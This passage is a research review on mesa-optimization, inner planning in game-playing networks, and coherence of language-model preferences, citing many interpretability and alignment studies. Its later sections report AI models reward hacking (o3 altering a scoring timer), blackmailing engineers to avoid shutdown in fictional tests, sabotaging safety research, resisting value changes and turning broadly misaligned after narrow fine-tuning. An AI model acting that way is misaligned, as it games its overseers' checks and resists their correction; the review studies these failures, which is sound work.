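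Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with a blocked route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

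These activations might only have reflected moves that the network chose in some other way. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the activations on the short route to represent "never" and those at the start of the long route to represent the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar-sized edits with random patterns.

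| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied widely, but the real edits were clearly more effective, especially in the third layer. An edit that represents "down" did more than tell the agent to go down, because the researchers stopped making the directional edit once the agent had taken the first step or push on the long route, and the network had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that the plan causes the moves. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

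Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store planned moves. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the share of levels the network solved, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3 per cent drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

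Some of the network's weights start routes next to boxes and targets, and others extend each route square by square. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so the network can backtrack. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Using this understanding, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. This kept longer routes stable and let the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

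### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network still plays well on its own. It had learned to predict the results of the engine's searches, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned to look ahead itself.

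The researchers chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves but a smaller one doesn't. In one, the player gives up a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers slightly changed the position so that the knight move was no longer best. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the player's second move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other moves combined) by an average of 1.88 across the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from this square, the square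 the researchers had altered and the destination of the first move, the most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections, but cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

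These findings concern one line of play, but a search has to compare several. To test for this, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Disrupting the information about a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so it seems to compare them. Cruz also found faint traces of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move. The parts of the network involved varied with the position. One mattered more when checkmate was near, and another when it wasn't. Cruz can't rule out that this is sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning.

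### When caution overrides the plan

Even when the network finds the right move, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have played the winning move at an earlier layer but its final output was a different move. In these puzzles, the look-ahead mechanism was working much as it does in puzzles the network solves.

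In 87 per cent of these puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play, which was stronger in the later layers than in the earlier ones. When they edited the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

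They also checked whether the training targets were wrong by running the search that produces them, which gave the winning move an average weight of 93.1 per cent. Positions like these were probably missing from the training games, so a habit that works in most games carried over to some where it fails. The base objective would have favoured the right move, and the network's look-ahead had found it, but a learned influence prevented the network from playing it. This bears on the dispute over whether a general planner takes over from the shards, because it is a clear case of a heuristic overriding something like a planner, at least in a network of this size.

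### Could anyone swap the objective?

If a network had a mesa-objective in the simplest sense, someone could replace that objective without changing the search, and the network would pursue the new one as skillfully as before. Wentworth expects engineers to be able to do this with a network's outermost search, but none of these studies has done it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks don't encode their goals directly, so there may be no stored goal to swap. Its researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier failed. This is only weak evidence that the networks had no goals, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and anyone could have told the networks apart by running them on examples.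 The failure does suggest that searching raw weights is a poor way to find an objective. Most of the other studies look at activations. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a language-model agent's activations for its plans in a navigation task.

In the maze and key games, the edits sent the agent to a different place or a different familiar target, but didn't give it a new kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese.

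The chess network has an evaluator, because its designers gave it a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Someone who assumed the evaluator was the network's objective would therefore predict the wrong move in those puzzles. The researchers managed to adjust the network's caution, which is only one influence on its choice.

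The Sokoban network comes closest to having a separable objective. Taufeeque and colleagues say that it is a mesa-optimizer and that the activations in its path channels serve as its learned values. Unlike the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step, these values don't measure the length of a route. The network usually takes short routes because they connect first. For example, if a route grows by one square from each end every round, a six-square route is complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. The preference for short routes is part of how the search works, so nobody could replace it without changing the search.

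The same activations represent both the plan and how good it is, so it's debatable whether the network has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The study gives much stronger evidence of inner search than of a distinct inner objective.

The preference for targets may be easier to separate, because the weights that start routes at targets are different from those that extend them. An experimenter could try changing only the first set, so that routes start from another kind of square, and see whether the agent pushes boxes there just as skilfully. If it did, the network would have an objective that someone could replace, though only with another place to push boxes. If it became clumsy or kept returning to the old targets, its goal would probably be spread through the rest of the network.

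## Do large language models grow more coherent as they become more capable?

The maze, Sokoban and chess networks each do one kind of task. A large language model may write a poem, repair a program and answer a company's email, so it has many more chances to act as if it had different aims in different contexts. Its size also makes its plans harder to trace, and most of the evidence about its aims comes from its behaviour. Two teams have used such evidence to study whether models look more like agents with a single objective as they improve. One found that the models' preferences fit a single ranking more closely as they improve, while the other found that their mistakes on long, hard tasks look less like the pursuit of any goal.

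### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, contrast this with an AI that is a "hot mess" and fails differently each time. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

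$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

A question with two possible answers shows how the measure behaves. Under squared distance, a wrong answer counts as an error of 2 and a right one as 0.

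| How often the model is wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is the most reliable of the three and has the highest error-incoherence, because its few mistakes are lapses from a correct habit. A high figure therefore describes a model's mistakes and doesn't mean that its behaviour is erratic overall. (The study's main results use a logarithmic version of the split, but the squared version gave similar ones.)

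The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in matters of safety. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers compared responses to the same question. The longer half were still much more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget didn't have this effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a result of confusion than a cause of it.

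On easy general-knowledge questions, the mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as scattered, though this trend is noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of question.

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer. This hand-written program took fixed-length steps down a bowl-shaped surface towards its lowest point. The networks read the current position as a string of digits and learned to write out the program's next step. The researchers then let each network follow its own steps from new starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned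 to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The paper describes this as a way of training a mesa-optimizer, but a network can copy an optimizer's steps without being one. It could learn which direction goes with each position without comparing options. The researchers also chose the objective, so the experiment can't show what objective a network would acquire if nobody gave it one to imitate.

The main measure also can't detect the kind of inconsistency that shard theory predicts. The office robot that always tidies in a littered room and always recharges in a corridor does the same thing every time it is in the same situation. Its variance is zero, so any mistakes it made would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But an AI that cared only about paperclips and often made arithmetic slips would look like a hot mess.

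Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed quantity are vanishingly rare. Their rarity doesn't mean training won't produce them, since systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare and training produces those. The other reason Hägele and colleagues give is more convincing. Small deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and an AI acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

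### One ranking of five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences instead of mistakes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". By asking repeatedly and in both orders, they estimated how often a model would choose each outcome over the other.

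They then tried to reproduce these choices with a single utility function. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ and some random variation, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns a difference measured in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

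The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles, like the one in the money pump, were also rarer in larger models, and the largest had them in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples, whereas coin flips would produce them in a quarter. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected utility maximizer would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

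These results contradict the hot-mess study less directly than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measure. They also compare choices across many different pairs of options, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare repeated answers to the same question. So a model could improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

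Neither study varies the context in the way that would best test shard theory. All 500 outcomes appeared in the same kind of questionnaire. A model might rank them consistently there but choose by quite different standards when repairing software.

### What the rankings depend on

In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from making the model choose. They asked GPT-4o about the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some over others. When they added a middle option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

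Another critic blamed the wording. The original question was which of two pieces of news described the better world, and news that a doctor has cured an American of malaria also implies that malaria has reached America. With a reworded question, GPT-4o's preferences among nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, because letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. He still thought they had utilities in a meaningful sense.

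Both criticisms concern a few striking preferences in one or two models. They don't explain why cycles among 500 outcomes should become rarer as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to that question because it made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the options were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some weak models tended to pick whichever option appeared in a certain position, which creates cycles. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60. In a second test, with tasks from real occupations, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

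Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair, but the reason matters for shard theory. If weak models often choose by position and strong ones don't, coherence will rise with capability even if the strong models' values are no more unified.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a stricter test to seven open models. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the question fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit,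 one model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings, in which the model uses one for each answer, often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", which sounds much like shard theory, but they claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. Their method also found nearly five rankings in one model's answers about which of two American cities is larger. The size of a city isn't a matter of taste, so at least some of these rankings must come from patchy knowledge rather than competing values. For Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models, the method found only one ranking in the car dilemmas and about three in judgments of which jokes are funnier.

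A consistent ranking may also have little influence on anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the questionnaire with seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, the sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since entries written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons.

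Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a mesa-objective to guide a search. The rankings in this experiment predict questionnaire answers extremely well, but they don't seem to guide the writing at all, so the fitted utility function probably isn't the model's objective.

Evidence from inside the models is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and more accurately in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations that tracks which task the ordinary assistant prefers, and in one model they could change the assistant's choices by pushing the activations along it. When a prompt gave the model an evil character whose preferences ran opposite to the assistant's, the same direction partly predicted and controlled that character's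 choices. So the model may use some of the same machinery to evaluate options whichever character it plays, while the context determines what that machinery favours, which would fall somewhere between a collection of separate shards and a fixed objective.

### How far does a trained disposition spread?

Another test for unified values is to change a model's behaviour in one context and see whether its behaviour changes in others. If each disposition is tied to the context that produced it, little else should change.

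In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misalignment disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

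The misalignment spread widely, but it still depended on context. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was present. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported the same effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced much of the effect to a pattern of activations associated with morally dubious characters in the model's pretraining text. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed the misalignment.

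These results suggest that narrow training can strengthen a whole character that the model could already play. Such a character is broader than the shard in the juice story, which grows from one kind of reward. The effect still follows the rule from the kitchen and garden example, that a habit spreads in proportion to the features two contexts share. For a language model, sabotaging someone's program and giving them poisonous advice may share many features.

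Dispositions can also pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Training on numbers written by a misaligned model also made the second model misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were derived from different original models. So when one system trains another, a check of the training data could miss the dispositions being passed on.

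Good behaviour seems harder to spread. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers when this would prevent their shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and included hardly any tool use. They think that in a situation the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on how AIs behave in the stories it was trained on. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

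Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios very like the tests. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant resists the temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement and also improved behaviour on a broader, separate assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

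A person would say that the imitations resembled the tests far more closely than the advice did. But many different characters could resist one temptation, including one that merely recognizes this kind of scenario, while fewer would carefully explain why deception would be wrong. This may also help explain why bad behaviour spread so readily in the insecure-code experiment, since there are few innocent reasons to secretly plant security flaws in a user's program.

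Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on imitations of a test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits. This is roughly what shard theory would predict if the training mostly built habits for that one kind of scenario.

### Does reward return as the goal?

If training did produce a single objective, reward itself would be an obvious candidate. Chan, who otherwise sympathizes with much of shard theory, argues that training on many kinds of task favours reward as the objective. Many things accompany reward in any one task, as the wall accompanied the coin, but the wider the range of tasks, the fewer of them accompany it in every one. An agent that pursues an imperfect substitute will sometimes lose reward, so training will favour an agent that represents reward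 and pursues it directly.

To see how strong this pressure could be, suppose pursuing a substitute for reward leads to the same behaviour as pursuing reward in nine out of ten kinds of task. The chance that the substitute never lowers the agent's reward is 59 per cent if training includes five kinds of task, but only about 0.5 per cent if it includes fifty.

One reader replied that engineers don't want their models to chase reward, so they will adjust or stop the training when they see it happening. Chan answered that engineers need some measure to tell them when to stop, so they are selecting for a combination of that measure and the reward. Another reader doubted that training ever gets far enough for the argument to apply, because the world always contains something new.

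The argument also has a gap that neither reader mentioned. It shows that one broad substitute is unlikely to survive fifty kinds of task, but an agent with fifty narrow habits, each suited to one kind, would lose no reward. Training would favour pursuing reward over these habits only if it also favoured simple networks or kept presenting tasks that no existing habit fits. The second condition may well hold for language models, which now train on a very wide variety of problems.

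Models learn to exploit flaws in the way engineers score them, which is known as reward hacking. The research organization METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it altered the timer that measured how fast its program ran. On another set of tasks, the rate was under 1 per cent. METR suggests that the rates may differ because o3 could see the scoring program in the first set. An agent that wanted a high score would cheat more when it could see how to, but so would an agent that had only learned to look for shortcuts in scoring programs.

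*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, comes closer to distinguishing a model that cares about reward from one that repeats a trick. They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a test, such as stuffing a poem with words that a grader was known to look for. Afterwards the model preferred graders who knew less. When asked to write a reward function for itself, it tended to write one that gave it the maximum reward whatever it did. This is much more like caring about reward. However, every training example rewarded gaming, so the experiment shows that a model can acquire this disposition, but not that ordinary training produces it.

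In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried something closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways, cooperating with imaginary criminals and trying to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared.

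That last result is good evidence for the view of reward as a chisel. The two models received rewards for much the same actions but ended up with very different dispositions, apparently because they had different understandings of what they were doing. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner found something similar in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They prompted a model to cheat, kept only the answers in which it hadn't, and removed the prompt before training on them. The trained model cheated more often than before. Some of the reasoning in the honest answers still dealt with cheating, and the training probably strengthened that too.

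Models' choices of task give mixed evidence. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model might do this because it expects a poor rating for such an answer, or because past ratings have made it less likely to approach the subject. The models also avoided tedious work, and almost always preferred questions that invited the abstract musing they produce when writing freely. Neither preference is an obvious way to earn reward, since companies train models to do tedious work for people. Even if these models pursue reward, they have other inclinations too.

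Badly chosen rewards could produce a consistent bias even if the model does not have reward as its goal. Hägele and colleagues distinguish bias caused by failing to learn the training objective from bias caused by training on the wrong objective. They expect the first kind to shrink, along with variance, as models improve, which would leave the second as the main source of error. They would therefore put relatively more effort into preventing reward hacking and correcting poorly specified goals. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they could not measure how large the second kind of bias is.

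### Can present models tell us about later ones?

Both of the main studies extrapolate to future systems from trends that depend on the measure each team chose. Hägele and colleagues think that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Mazeika and colleagues expect models to increasingly use their utilities when they act, and warn that larger models are already more opposed to having their values changed, at least in their answers to a questionnaire.

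Some researchers think no such trend can answer the question. Turner's diamond AI settles on one utility function only once it can rewrite itself, and Ngo's politician thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning it. If these accounts are right, we should expect models to be incoherent before such a change, so incoherence in today's models is not reassuring, and neither is evidence of good behaviour.

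Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) object to arguments of this kind in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the case for catastrophe consists of stories that no observation could refute. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and their critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence and ignore other kinds of argument.

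Today's evidence can't favour either a theory that predicts a sudden change or one that doesn't if both give the same probability to everything we see today. But if a theory makes no predictions until it is too late to act on them, its support comes entirely from its premises, and researchers can test some of those now. For example, the argument for a values handshake assumes that an agent will notice when its own choices conflict, decide on a rule and then follow it in every context.

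The record so far should make both sides cautious. Claude's early safety training worked well in chats but failed when the same models began to use tools, a much smaller change than the one from present systems to an AI that can redesign itself. Anyone who had judged those models by their chats would have been too optimistic. But the change in context also didn't reveal a single hidden objective. Better training data greatly reduced the misbehaviour, which the researchers attribute to the models falling back on stories about AIs.

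An experimenter could test the handshake's premise, that reflection unifies an agent's values, by showing a current model pairs of its own conflicting choices and asking it to write a rule that settles them. The experimenter would then train the model on its rule and check whether it follows the rule, without being shown it, when writing software, advising a user and choosing between tasks. If each new generation of models did so more reliably, that would suggest the premise is right. If models followed the rule only in the questionnaire where they wrote it, current models would still lack an ability the argument depends on, and their behaviour would tell us little about agents that have it.
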